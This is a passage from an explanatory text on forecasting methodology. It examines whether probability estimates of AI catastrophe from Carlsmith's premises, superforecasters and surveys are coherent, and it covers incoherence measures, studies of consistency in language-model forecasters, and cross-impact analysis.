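The group ended up assigning higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. Its 2023 medians imply about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage and a 0.5% chance of disempowerment.

The last two rows of the table show that the product of medians was about three times the median overall answer in 2022 but only about a fifth of it in 2023.

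The individual answers explain the 2022 gap. Of the 20 people who gave a number for every premise, 14 gave at least one premise a probability of 10% or less, which was enough to make their product small. But they disagreed about which premise was unlikely. Several gave their lowest number to disempowerment, and others to premise 1, 3, 4 or 6. The median for each premise therefore stayed at 13.5% or above, although most forecasters thought that at least one premise would probably fail. The median of their 20 products is 0.14%. The linear pool, which is the mean of the same products, is 1.5%, and two people with products of 16% and 8% account for four fifths of it.

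Good Judgment's spreadsheet gives only the medians for 2023, so nobody can use it to repeat this calculation. The fivefold gap could have arisen even if every superforecaster was coherent, because the three forecasters in the first example were all consistent and still produced a ninefold gap in the same direction. It might also have arisen because somebody lowered their answer to premise 5 after the discussion but did not update their overall answer, which would be a real inconsistency. Others may have included routes to catastrophe outside the six premises in their overall answer.

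The median for premise 6 is particularly sensitive to small changes in the group. In 2022, nine of the 20 gave the premise at least 95% and seven gave it 20% or less, so the median of 76.5% fell in a range with only four people. A few people changing their minds or joining the group can move such a median a long way, which may be why it fell to 40%.

Some of the low answers are also hard to understand as conditional probabilities. One person gave a 0.1% chance that permanently disempowering nearly everyone would count as an existential catastrophe. They may have had an unusual view of what makes the future valuable, or may have estimated the chance of catastrophe without assuming the disempowerment. Carlsmith was less willing to defer to the forecasters on premise 6 because he saw it as largely philosophical.

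Carlsmith said the review had moved him only somewhat towards lower numbers. Its written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his, as superforecasters did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

### Three totals from one review

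Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The median forecasts in May 2023 were a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, the median chance that loss of control over it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200 was 6%. Multiplying the two medians, 40% and 6%, gives 2.4%.

The review therefore contains three numbers that could be quoted as the superforecasters' risk of AI catastrophe: 0.2%, 1% and 2.4%. The last two are easy to reconcile, because the 2.4% covers another 130 years and does not require a trillion dollars of damage. One person could coherently expect a 1% risk by 2070 and a further 1.4% from the same AGI systems afterwards. The 2.4% is also a product of two medians, so it may be far from what a typical forecaster would have said about the combined event.

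The forecasts for the arrival of AI are harder to reconcile. The group gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 but AGI only 40%. If every AGI counts as an APS system, a single forecaster with both views must think that, if APS systems exist by 2070, there is a 50% chance that AGI does not. Carlsmith noted that the numbers are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap. An AI that outperforms the best humans at military strategy and scientific research might still fail a test of general intelligence, for example because it cannot do household tasks. The probabilities alone are not enough to judge whether such cases justify a 40-point gap, because that depends on the tests.

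### Each forecaster's own product

The superforecasters' survey had one new question, which was about the multiple-stage fallacy and tested directly for incoherence. They had to say whether the product of their probabilities for the premises differed much from the probability they would have given directly to the same path, and if so, in which direction.

The published numbers allow a rough comparison. For 13 of the 21 forecasters, the overall answer almost exactly matches the product of the probabilities they gave for the premises, probably because they multiplied them. One of these forecasters gave an overall risk of 0.000002%, which equals the rounded product and is unlikely to have come from intuition. The matches are therefore little evidence of what these forecasters would have answered if asked for the overall risk directly.

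Two others gave only an upper limit for the overall risk, and one of those also skipped premise 3. The remaining six gave overall answers that differ from their products:

| Forecaster | Product of own premises | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |
| Non-expert 10 | 0.0002% | "20% or around 0%" |

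Four of the six gave an overall answer clearly higher than the product of their answers for the premises, as critics of multiplication would predict. But the two largest of those gaps may come from a misunderstanding. The overall answers of AI expert 4 (5%) and AI expert 9 (15%) each match that person's answer for premise 5, so both may have given the chance of disaster assuming that the earlier premises were true. Non-expert 10's "20%" likewise matches their answer for premise 6, and the alternative, "around 0%", fits the product.

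AI expert 10 gave two sets of forecasts, one for each of two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them for the spreadsheet. Averaging each premise separately can change the product, as in the examples above, but here it can explain only part of the gap. No two sets of forecasts with those averages could have a mean product above about 0.03%, so an overall answer of 0.1% is still too high for the six-premise path.

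An overall answer higher than the product of the stages is coherent if the forecaster was including other routes to catastrophe, but Non-expert 6's answer is lower than the product, which is incoherent. This is the only clear case among the 21, and it is mild, because lowering Non-expert 6's probabilities for premises 3 and 4 from 100% to about 87% each would bring the product down to 12%.

### Uncertainty within each stage

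So far each forecaster has given a single number for each stage. Many people would rather give a range, such as 10% to 80%, and multiplying several such ranges might give a different answer.

Suppose someone thinks that each of two stages has a probability of either 20% or 80%, and finds the two values equally plausible. Each stage then has an average probability of 50%. If the uncertainties are unrelated, the chance that both stages happen is 25%, exactly as if the person had said 50% for each. But if whatever makes one stage likely also makes the other likely, the stages are either both at 20% or both at 80%. The chance that both happen is then the average of 4% and 64%, which is 34%. In general, for uncertain stage probabilities X and Y:

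$$E(XY) = E(X)\,E(Y) + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

E means the average, and Cov, the covariance, is positive if X and Y tend to be high together. Uncertainty within the stages therefore changes the overall probability only if the uncertainties are correlated, and a positive correlation between two stages raises their combined probability.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an entry in a Future Fund essay contest, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. A health economist who posts as Froolow put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, assuming that somebody invents AGI. The Future Fund's estimate was 15%. Froolow argued that people concerned about AI had overestimated the risk because they ignored the uncertainty within each stage.

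Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Froolow adapted Carlsmith's premises for the survey by assuming that AGI would be invented, dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a stage to exclude cases in which somebody deliberately tells the AI to do something catastrophic.

A computer then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, it picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each stage, and multiplied the answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to study why humans have found no sign of alien civilisations. Just over half of the artificial forecasts gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

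Froolow explains the low results by noting that high and low answers do not cancel out. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a 100% answer at the last stage cannot raise that product. This explains why many of the 5,000 products are small, but it does not lower their mean. When the computer picks the answers independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, apart from random error. The mean of the 5,000 products was about 9.7%.

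The 1.6% is a different kind of average, the geometric mean of odds. Froolow converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. This method gives very low probabilities much more influence than an ordinary average does. The geometric mean of odds for 10% and 0.001% is about 0.1%, while their ordinary average is 5%.

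Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean of odds for combining the opinions of people who have considered the same evidence, and a commenter on the essay said it had done well in two large comparisons. But Froolow describes the 5,000 results as possible worlds, some safe and some dangerous, and the overall risk across equally likely worlds is the ordinary mean. Another commenter illustrated this with the chance that two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. The chance of two heads is therefore either 1% or 49%, or 25% overall. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, so somebody who used it would turn down good bets.

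The 1.6% conflicts with Froolow's description of the results. If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. Froolow replied that either average was defensible and that the spread of results mattered more than any single number.

The artificial forecasts also assume that a person's answer to one stage is independent of their answers to the others. Suppose a sceptic gives each of six stages a probability of 10% and a worrier gives each 99%. Their products are about one in a million and 94%, so if each person is equally likely to be right, the risk is 47%. If a computer instead picks each stage's answer at random from the two, most forecasts combine high and low answers, only one in 64 has the worrier's number at every stage, and the mean falls to 2.6%.

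*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* acknowledges that correlation could undermine its method. Froolow found more positive correlations between the answers than chance would produce, but thought them too weak to change the conclusion. In reply to commenters, Froolow also multiplied each respondent's own answers, which keeps the correlations intact:

| Way of combining the 42 people's answers | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
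|---|---|---|
| Average each stage, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Mix the answers at random, multiply, then average | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together raises the ordinary mean from 9.7% to 17.3%, which is above the Future Fund's 15%. The claim that people had overestimated the risk almost tenfold does not survive this. (A few people skipped questions, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.)

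Froolow judged the effect of correlation by the geometric mean, which rises only from 1.6% to 2.3%. But the geometric mean is a poor measure of this effect. When probabilities are low, it depends almost entirely on the average of their logarithms. Shuffling answers between people doesn't change that average, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors.

The superforecasters' answers from 2022 show the same effect. Mixing their answers to Carlsmith's premises at random would give a mean of 0.9%, compared with 1.5% when each person's answers stay together. The correlation therefore also matters in a group far less worried about AI than Froolow's respondents.

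Froolow's low figure also depends on a few extreme answers. When a commenter asked what would happen without them, Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each stage, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Merging some of the stages, however, hardly changed the geometric mean.

Froolow's broader point, that the average hides a very wide spread, still holds when each person's answers are kept together. The ordinary mean is then more than seven times the geometric mean, which can happen only if some people's products are far smaller than others'. Froolow concludes that funders should try to find out whether we live in a safe or a dangerous world, and thinks the most useful thing to learn is whether humans could contain an AI that tried to take over. But the survey measured a spread of opinions, which is not the same as a spread of possible worlds. It would record the same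 50% for someone who expects AI to be either almost certainly safe or almost certainly fatal as for someone who thinks the outcome depends on luck.

The survey also asked respondents to estimate the same risk directly, and the average answer was 23.2%. Multiplying the average estimates for each stage gives 18.7%, which Froolow thought was close enough to show that respondents were fairly consistent. But a product of averages cannot show whether each person's answers were consistent. The direct estimates should be compared with the products of each person's own stage estimates. Using the geometric mean of odds for both, the direct estimates average 23.2% and the products average 2.3%.

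If each respondent's direct estimate had equalled the product of their own stage estimates, the two averages would have been the same. At least some respondents must therefore have given direct estimates far above what their stages implied. Part of the tenfold gap may be an artefact, because Froolow changed every answer of 0% to 1%. This raises a direct estimate of zero to 1%, but the product of several 1% answers is still minute. Some respondents may also have been thinking of other routes to catastrophe when they answered the direct question.

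## Measuring how incoherent a set of judgments is

In the superforecasters' review, Non-expert 6's stage probabilities multiplied to 16%, but their overall answer was 12%. AI expert 10's multiplied to 0.005%, but their overall answer was 0.1%. If both overall answers were about the six-premise path, both people were incoherent. Non-expert 6 has the larger error in percentage points, at four points compared with less than a tenth of a point for AI expert 10. But AI expert 10's error is larger as a ratio, because their two numbers differ by a factor of 20 and Non-expert 6's by a factor of only 1.3.

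Which of two sets of judgments is more incoherent can depend on the measure. A researcher can calculate how badly the judgments break a rule of probability, how far they are from the nearest coherent set, or how much profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against them.

### The size of a broken identity

The simplest measure is the amount by which the judgments miss an equation they should satisfy. In the three-judgment example, P(A) = 0.5 and P(B|A) = 0.4 imply that P(A and B) is 0.2, but the direct estimate is 0.1, so the gap is 0.1. This gap is easy to calculate, and the researcher can see which rule the person broke.

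But the size of the gap depends on how the researcher writes the equation. Dividing 0.1 by P(A) gives an implied P(B|A) of 0.2, which is 0.2 below the stated 0.4. Dividing 0.1 by P(B|A) instead gives an implied P(A) of 0.25, which is 0.25 below the stated 0.5. The same three judgments therefore get a score of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.25.

A researcher can also miss an inconsistency by checking the wrong equations. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to each of three outcomes, only one of which can happen. The three probabilities add up to 120%, but checking them in pairs would not reveal the problem, because any two add up to only 80%.

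### The distance to the nearest coherent set

A distance measure considers all the judgments together and asks how much they would have to change to become coherent. The researcher has to choose how to add up the changes. If only the largest change counts, the nearest coherent set in the example is 44.6%, 34.6% and 15.4%, which moves each judgment by 5.4 points. If the researcher minimises the sum of the squared changes, it is 47.3%, 36.5% and 17.3%. (The nearest set can also serve as a repaired version of the judgments, but here only the distance matters.)

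Counting only the largest change ignores every inconsistency except the worst. Someone who gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its denial is five points from coherence by this measure. If they make the same mistake about a second, unrelated claim, they are still five points away, but the sum of the changes doubles.

Asking more questions can raise the largest-change distance but never lower it, as Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. A person who answered 60 questions may therefore look less coherent than one who answered six, even if both think equally clearly.

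### The profit a bettor could guarantee

The person in the three-judgment example lost ten cents to the Dutch book described earlier. With tickets ten times as large, the loss would have been a dollar, so measuring incoherence requires dividing the bookmaker's profit by something. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides it by the money that one side has to hold in reserve to cover the bets, which gives two rates, one for each side.

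Andrews and Sarkar divide the profit by the combined face value of the tickets. In the example, the three tickets have face values of $1, 40 cents and $1, so the bettor makes 10 cents on $2.40, or 4.2 cents per dollar. No other combination of bets on these three judgments guarantees more per dollar.

When none of the probabilities is conditional, this profit equals the largest-change distance. The person who gave 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its denial would have to move each number by one point to be coherent, and a bettor can make two cents from them on tickets worth $2, or one cent per dollar. In the three-judgment example, the profit is 4.2 cents but the distance is 5.4 points, because one of the bets is cancelled if A does not happen.

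A bettor can also exploit someone who changes their estimate in a predictable direction. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives D/(1 + D) as the largest share of that person's starting wealth that a bettor can be sure of taking. For a yes-or-no event, D is the difference between the person's current probability and the one they should expect to have after updating. In an earlier example, someone put the risk of extinction at 10%, but their conditional answers implied 13%. D is then 0.03, so a bettor could take up to 2.9% of their wealth. The bettor profits from the disagreement between the two numbers, so this does not show that either is a bad forecast.

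### The conditional check, worked through

All these bets require the person to keep trading at the same prices however much they lose. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead treat the forecasts as opening prices in a market where each trade moves the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from r to s receives ln(s/r) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)) dollars if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm and a negative amount is a loss. The measure of incoherence is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by moving the prices to a coherent set.

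In the three-judgment example, the trader moves P(A) from 0.5 to some new value p, P(B|A) from 0.4 to q, and P(A and B) from 0.1 to j, which must equal p × q. The market for P(B|A) pays nothing if A does not happen. The trader's profit is:

| What happens | Profit |
|---|---|
| A and B | ln(p/0.5) + ln(q/0.4) + ln(j/0.1) |
| A without B | ln(p/0.5) + ln((1 − q)/0.6) + ln((1 − j)/0.9) |
| No A | ln((1 − p)/0.5) + ln((1 − j)/0.9) |

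The trader guarantees the most by making all three profits equal. Setting the profit for "A without B" equal to the profit for "no A" gives:

$$\frac{1-p}{p(1-q)} = \frac{0.5}{0.5 \times 0.6} = \frac{5}{3}$$

Since pq = j, this simplifies to p = (3 + 5j)/8. Setting the profit for "A and B" equal to the profit for "A without B" gives:

$$\frac{(1-q)(1-j)}{q\,j} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.1} = 13.5$$

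Substituting for p and q turns the left side into 3(1 − j)²/(8j²), so (1 − j)/j = 6 and j = 1/7. Then p = 13/28 and q = 4/13. The trader's coherent prices are about 0.464 for A, 0.308 for B given A, and 0.143 for both A and B.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers inside them, which makes the result easy to check:

| What happens | Product of the ratios | Profit |
|---|---|---|
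| A and B | 13/14 × 10/13 × 10/7 = 50/49 | 0.0202 |
| A without B | 13/14 × 15/13 × 20/21 = 50/49 | 0.0202 |
| No A | 15/14 × 20/21 = 50/49 | 0.0202 |

The trader makes about two cents whatever happens. This profit is also 0.020 nats, since the nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. No other prices guarantee more, because the payments follow a proper scoring rule. Anyone who believed the new prices would expect to lose by moving them again, so any other prices must pay less in at least one of the three cases.

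The same steps give a general formula. Let x be the probability of "A and B" that the first two judgments imply, and c the direct estimate:

$$\text{profit} = -2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{x\,c} + \sqrt{(1-x)(1-c)}\right)$$

Paleka and colleagues use the same formula when a forecaster answers two wordings of the same question differently. By this measure, the person in the example is therefore as incoherent as someone who answers 20% and then 10% to the same question. The trader's price of 1/7 corresponds to odds of 1 to 6, which is the geometric mean of the odds for 20% (1 to 4) and 10% (1 to 9).

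This logarithmic market has another advantage over bets at fixed prices, which is that the guaranteed profit is also an improvement in score. The coherent prices score 0.020 nats better than the original judgments in every case. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues that the amount a bettor can take from people is a poor measure of how well their probabilities would guide their actions, and that strictly proper scoring rules measure this better.

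### Why small probabilities need a different scale

The superforecasters' 2023 medians multiplied to 0.2%, while their median overall answer was 1%. The measures give very different results for a gap like this. Each pair of numbers in the table represents two answers to the same question.

| Two answers | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | Guaranteed profit in the logarithmic market |
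|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 10 | 0.41 | 0.010 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 | 0.81 | 0.020 |
| 12% and 16% (Non-expert 6) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| 50% and 50.8% | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.00006 |
| 0.2% and 1% | 0.8 | 1.62 | 0.003 |
| 0.005% and 0.1% (AI expert 10) | 0.095 | 3.00 | 0.0006 |

Probabilities of 0.2% and 1% differ by 0.8 percentage points, the same as 50% and 50.8%, but in log-odds they are as far apart as 50% and 83%. The fivefold difference matters to anyone who weighs the risk by its consequences, because with eight billion people alive, a 0.2% chance of extinction means 16 million expected deaths and a 1% chance means 80 million.

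The logarithmic market is only partly sensitive to this. It scores the gap between 0.2% and 1% about 50 times as high as the gap between 50% and 50.8%, but the profit from the first gap is still only 0.003. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as inconsistent if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit from giving 50% to one party's victory and 60% to the other's. Both superforecasters fall below that threshold.

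Paleka and colleagues also use a statistical test, which helps to explain why small gaps pass. They imagine a forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event occurred, much like the noise models of human judgment described earlier. They count how many standard deviations separate the actual forecasts from coherence and allow up to 2.58. The three judgments in the example are about 4.6 standard deviations away, so they fail. Answers of 0.2% and 1% to the same question pass at about 1.4 standard deviations, since they correspond to roughly one and four catastrophes in 400 simulations.

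Measuring in log-odds has its own drawbacks. The gap between one in a billion and one in a million is more than four times as large as the gap between 0.2% and 1%, although people can hardly tell such tiny probabilities apart. If somebody gives one stage a probability of zero and the whole path 1%, the gap is infinite. For AI catastrophe, it is probably best to report both probabilities along with the measure, so that readers can see whether a gap of 1.62 is between 0.2% and 1% or between 50% and 83%.

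### Coherence and accuracy in language models

Incoherence is convenient to measure in language models, which have been proposed as substitutes for human experts in risk models. A researcher can ask a model thousands of related questions in separate sessions, so that it has no access to its earlier answers.

Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, on ten kinds of consistency. They built sets of logically related questions from 242 questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 based on news articles, all about events in mid-2024. For the conditional check, the models estimated P(A), P(B|A) and P(A and B). A longer version of this check has three stages, like a short chain of premises.

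The models were often inconsistent. By the profit measure, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the conditional check on 41% of the sets built from platform questions and 66% of those built from news. It failed the three-stage version on 30% and 54%, respectively.

More consistent models also tended to forecast better. Across the models, the correlation between incoherence on the conditional check and the Brier score was 0.92 for platform questions and 0.71 for news questions. Lower is better for both measures. For the three-stage check, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.75. Some other checks had much weaker correlations, such as 0.14 and −0.24 for the check on "A or B".

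One possible reason is that forecasts near 50% can pass many of the other checks. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster who says 50% to everything is consistent about a claim and its denial, and about a claim in different words. But that forecaster fails the conditional check, because a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B given A imply a 25% chance of both, not 50%.

Stronger models may be both more consistent and more accurate, and the sample of models was small, so the correlation does not show that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make its probabilities for claims and their denials more consistent. Four rounds of adjustment cut that kind of inconsistency by almost 90%, but the model's score on the conditional check became twice as bad, and its Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Other kinds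 of adjustment improved the Brier score slightly, but none of the gains was reliable.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on stock prices. They chose 100 pairs of a stock and a date from late 2025. Each model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The 14 questions covered every combination of four basic ranges. A computer then found the set of bets that guaranteed the most profit per dollar staked.

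In one case, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either. The first two numbers add up to 78.33%, so a bettor can guarantee a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar by spreading the bets equally over the three events.

The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Because profit equals distance here, at least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities would have to move by about 20 percentage points, on average, to make the set coherent. The Brier scores, which measure accuracy, were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but 101 of the 105 pairs of models differed significantly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

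Some of the models may have been trained on data about late 2025, which could have improved their Brier scores. This does not undermine the finding that they were incoherent, since a model that had memorized the exact prices would have given perfectly coherent answers.

Coherence also depended heavily on the prompt. In further tests with GPT-OSS-120B, adding the user comment "my gut says the probability is around 70%" made the answers roughly ten times as incoherent. An unrelated remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% also made them significantly more incoherent, as did a relevant news headline and step-by-step forecasting instructions. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed almost all the incoherence.

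### What this means for forecasts of AI catastrophe

Neither study asked models about AI catastrophe, but both show that incoherence is easy to measure long before anyone knows the outcome. The closest test used 900 questions that Paleka and colleagues wrote about events before 2028, on subjects such as the economy and politics. GPT-4o failed the conditional check on 66% of these and the three-stage version on 65%. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's stock return two, five or ten years ahead. The average profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, more than three times the profit for the next day's return.

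It is much less certain whether a coherence test would reveal which models forecast catastrophe well. The evidence linking coherence to accuracy comes from questions with known answers, where models could draw on many similar past cases. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A model that gives AI catastrophe a probability of zero in every question would also pass the test.

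Even the best average in the stock test would be a large error for a small risk. A profit of 0.2 cents per dollar means that some probability has to change by 0.2 percentage points. That hardly matters for a stock with a 50% chance of rising, but it is as large as the product of the superforecasters' probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises, which is 0.2%. Models might make smaller errors on smaller probabilities, but the stock test does not show whether they do.

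A researcher who uses simulated experts for a chain like Carlsmith's would also have to ask for the overall risk, not only the six stage probabilities. If the researcher asked for all seven numbers in one prompt, the answers would probably be consistent, but perhaps only because the model multiplied the stage probabilities, as many of the superforecasters probably did. Asking for the overall risk in a separate session would be a better test, provided that the question excludes other routes to catastrophe.

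## Cross-impact analysis

Each probability in Carlsmith's chain applies only if all the earlier premises hold, so the chain describes a single path. In cross-impact analysis, forecasters judge how each event in a set would change the probability of every other. These judgments cover many possible futures, but there are many more of them than necessary, and they often contradict each other. Researchers have been proposing ways to deal with the contradictions since the early 1970s.

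### From a card game to a computer program

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes its first use, a game called Future. The Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away thousands of copies for its 100th anniversary. Each card described a future event and gave its probability, based largely on Gordon and Helmer's own judgment. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how to change the probabilities of other events, for instance by raising the probability of event 12 by 10% and lowering that of event 53 by 15%. By the end, players had sorted the cards into events that had happened and events that had not.

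In 1968, Gordon and a colleague named Hayward turned the game into a computer program. They recorded how the events influenced one another in a matrix with a row and a column for each event. The program picked events in random order, decided by chance whether each one happened, and adjusted the probabilities of the others. It repeated this a thousand times, and the share of runs in which an event happened was its new probability. This kind of repeated random trial is called a Monte Carlo simulation.

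*Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (Schindler, 1979) reviews this program and its early successors. In the 1968 version, one event could raise another's probability from p to at most p + p(1 − p). A 20% probability could therefore rise to at most 36%, and a 1% probability to at most 1.99%.

The program also made no adjustment when an event did not happen. Suppose A has a 50% chance and raises B's probability from 40% to 60%. In runs where the program decides A first, B has a 60% chance if A happens and a 40% chance if it doesn't, so B happens in 50% of those runs. That is correct if 40% was B's probability without A. But if 40% was B's overall probability, which already allows for A, the program has counted A's influence twice.

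Gordon prefers to ask for overall probabilities, and his later procedure, which works with odds, also makes an adjustment when an event does not happen. In his example, event 1 has a 25% chance, which rises to 60% if event 2 happens. Its odds go from 1/3 to 3/2, so the program multiplies them by 4.5 whenever event 2 happens. If event 3 happens too, which by itself would lower event 1's chance to 15%, the program also multiplies the odds by event 3's own factor and gets about 44%. That figure comes from assuming that event 3 has the same effect on the odds whether or not event 2 has happened, rather than from anyone's estimate.

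### A web of influences and a single chain

A forecaster who applied this method to Carlsmith's six premises would have to give six overall probabilities and 30 conditional ones, since each premise could affect each of the other five. Most cross-impact studies use between 10 and 40 events. A study of 40 events requires 1,560 conditional probabilities, and Gordon warns that people are likely to tire before they finish.

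A cross-impact matrix covers futures that Carlsmith's chain of conditional probabilities leaves out. His numbers don't show how likely a trillion dollars of damage would be if the incentives to build APS systems were weak. A matrix includes the overall probability of that damage, which the forecaster can use with the probability given strong incentives to calculate the probability given weak ones.

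However, the matrix lacks most of the conditional probabilities used in the chain. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 assumes that the first four premises all hold. The matrix would contain the probability of premise 5 given premise 3 and the probability given premise 4, but not the probability given both. Multiplying its entries therefore does not give the probability of the whole path.

The matrix also contains 15 redundant judgments, because the six overall probabilities and the joint probability of each of the 15 pairs, 21 numbers in total, are enough to calculate all 36. The redundant judgments have to agree with the rest, and usually nobody has made sure that they do.

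### Why elicited matrices are often impossible

The overall probabilities of two events limit how strongly one can depend on the other. The limits follow from the same identity that the conditional trees study used:

$$P(A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B) + P(\text{not } B)\,P(A \mid \text{not } B)$$

The last factor must be between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the highest possible P(A|B), and setting it to 1 gives the lowest:

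$$\frac{P(A)+P(B)-1}{P(B)} \;\le\; P(A \mid B) \;\le\; \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

P(A|B) must of course also be between 0 and 1 itself.

Suppose an expert says that P(A) = 0.3, P(B) = 0.5 and P(A|B) = 0.7. These estimates are incoherent because P(A|B) can't exceed P(A)/P(B), which is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Out of 100 futures, B would happen in 50 and A would happen in 35 of those, but P(A) = 0.3 means that A happens in only 30 futures altogether. The expert could fix this by raising P(A) to 0.35, lowering P(A|B) to 0.6, or lowering P(B) to about 0.43.

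The upper limit is especially strict for rare disasters, and the superforecasters in the conditional trees study often broke it at first.

Even when every answer is within these limits, the answers in the two directions must also imply the same chance that both events happen. Gordon illustrates his method with a study of the chemical industry. In it, the use of plastics has a 15% chance of growing sixfold, and government intervention in innovation has a 20% chance of increasing. If plastics grow, the chance of increased intervention rises to 30%, because people will demand more protection from pollution. If intervention increases, the chance that plastics grow falls to 10%. Gordon checks the 30% against its limits, which here are just 0 and 1, and finds no problem. But the 30% implies a 15% × 30% = 4.5% chance that both events happen, while the 10% implies a 20% × 10% = 2% chance.

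The two answers cannot both be right as conditional probabilities, because if B is more likely given A, then A must be more likely given B. They do make sense as claims about causes, since plastics could provoke regulation and regulation could hold back plastics. The usual question, what the new probability of one event would be if another occurred, invites people to think about causes. AI forecasters could easily make the same mistake by saying that an AI accident would make strict regulation more likely and that strict regulation would make an accident less likely.

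A Monte Carlo simulation can hide this contradiction. With only these two events, the simulation determines plastics growth first in half the runs, and both events happen in 4.5% of those. It determines intervention first in the other half, and both happen in 2% of those. The combined result is about 3.25%, which matches neither figure. Apart from random error, plastics still grow in 15% of all runs and the government still intervenes in 20%, so the simulation doesn't produce the difference between initial and final probabilities that Gordon treats as a possible sign of inconsistent judgments.

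A matrix can be incoherent even if the estimates for every pair of events are coherent. Suppose an expert gives three events a 50% chance each and says that no two of them can happen together. Any two of the events could exclude each other, but if all three did, their total probability would be 150%. For the estimates to be coherent, the chance of one event given another must average at least a third across the pairs.

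### Early ways of handling inconsistent answers

Schindler describes several responses to the problem. Enzer, an early critic of the 1968 program, used a simple rule for pairs. In the example with P(A) = 0.3, P(B) = 0.5 and P(A|B) = 0.7, P(A|not B) would have to be −0.1. Enzer's rule raises it to 0, which lowers P(A|B) to 0.6. He assumed that the respondent had the direction of the influence right but had exaggerated its size.

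Norman Dalkey developed a way to calculate the probabilities of scenarios, meaning complete lists of which events happen and which do not. But his method needed a consistent matrix. He also pointed out that judgments about pairs of events are not enough to determine how likely a scenario is. Forecasters would have to estimate how larger groups of events interact or find a better assumption about those interactions.

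Murray Turoff assumed that respondents would give answers that were consistent in their own terms, and he did not think the answers had to obey the usual rules for conditional probabilities. He had a computer show respondents the consequences of their answers so that they could revise the answers until they were satisfied. Mitchell and Tydeman later objected that people seem to imagine one event happening before the other, so the question should specify the order. They asked for the probability of B if A happens first, and calculated the ordinary conditional probabilities from such answers. An expert could then say without contradiction that plastics encourage later regulation and that regulation discourages later growth in plastics.

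In SMIC-74, Duperrin and Godet used a computer program to correct incoherence in experts' probability estimates. For n events there are 2ⁿ scenarios, and the program searched for scenario probabilities that minimized the squared differences from the experts' judgments. Any such set is coherent, so the program could use it to calculate a coherent replacement for every original estimate. However, Mitchell and Tydeman noted that many different sets could fit the estimates equally well, which makes a ranking of the scenarios partly arbitrary.

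Jackson and Lawton (1976) gave the harshest assessment, in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*. They set out the requirements for a coherent matrix and derived limits on the probability that several events all happen, which they thought could replace Monte Carlo simulation. They concluded that the method had too many problems to be used quantitatively in its existing form, but that it could still promote discussion and serve as a rough guide.

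### Fitting a distribution one factor at a time

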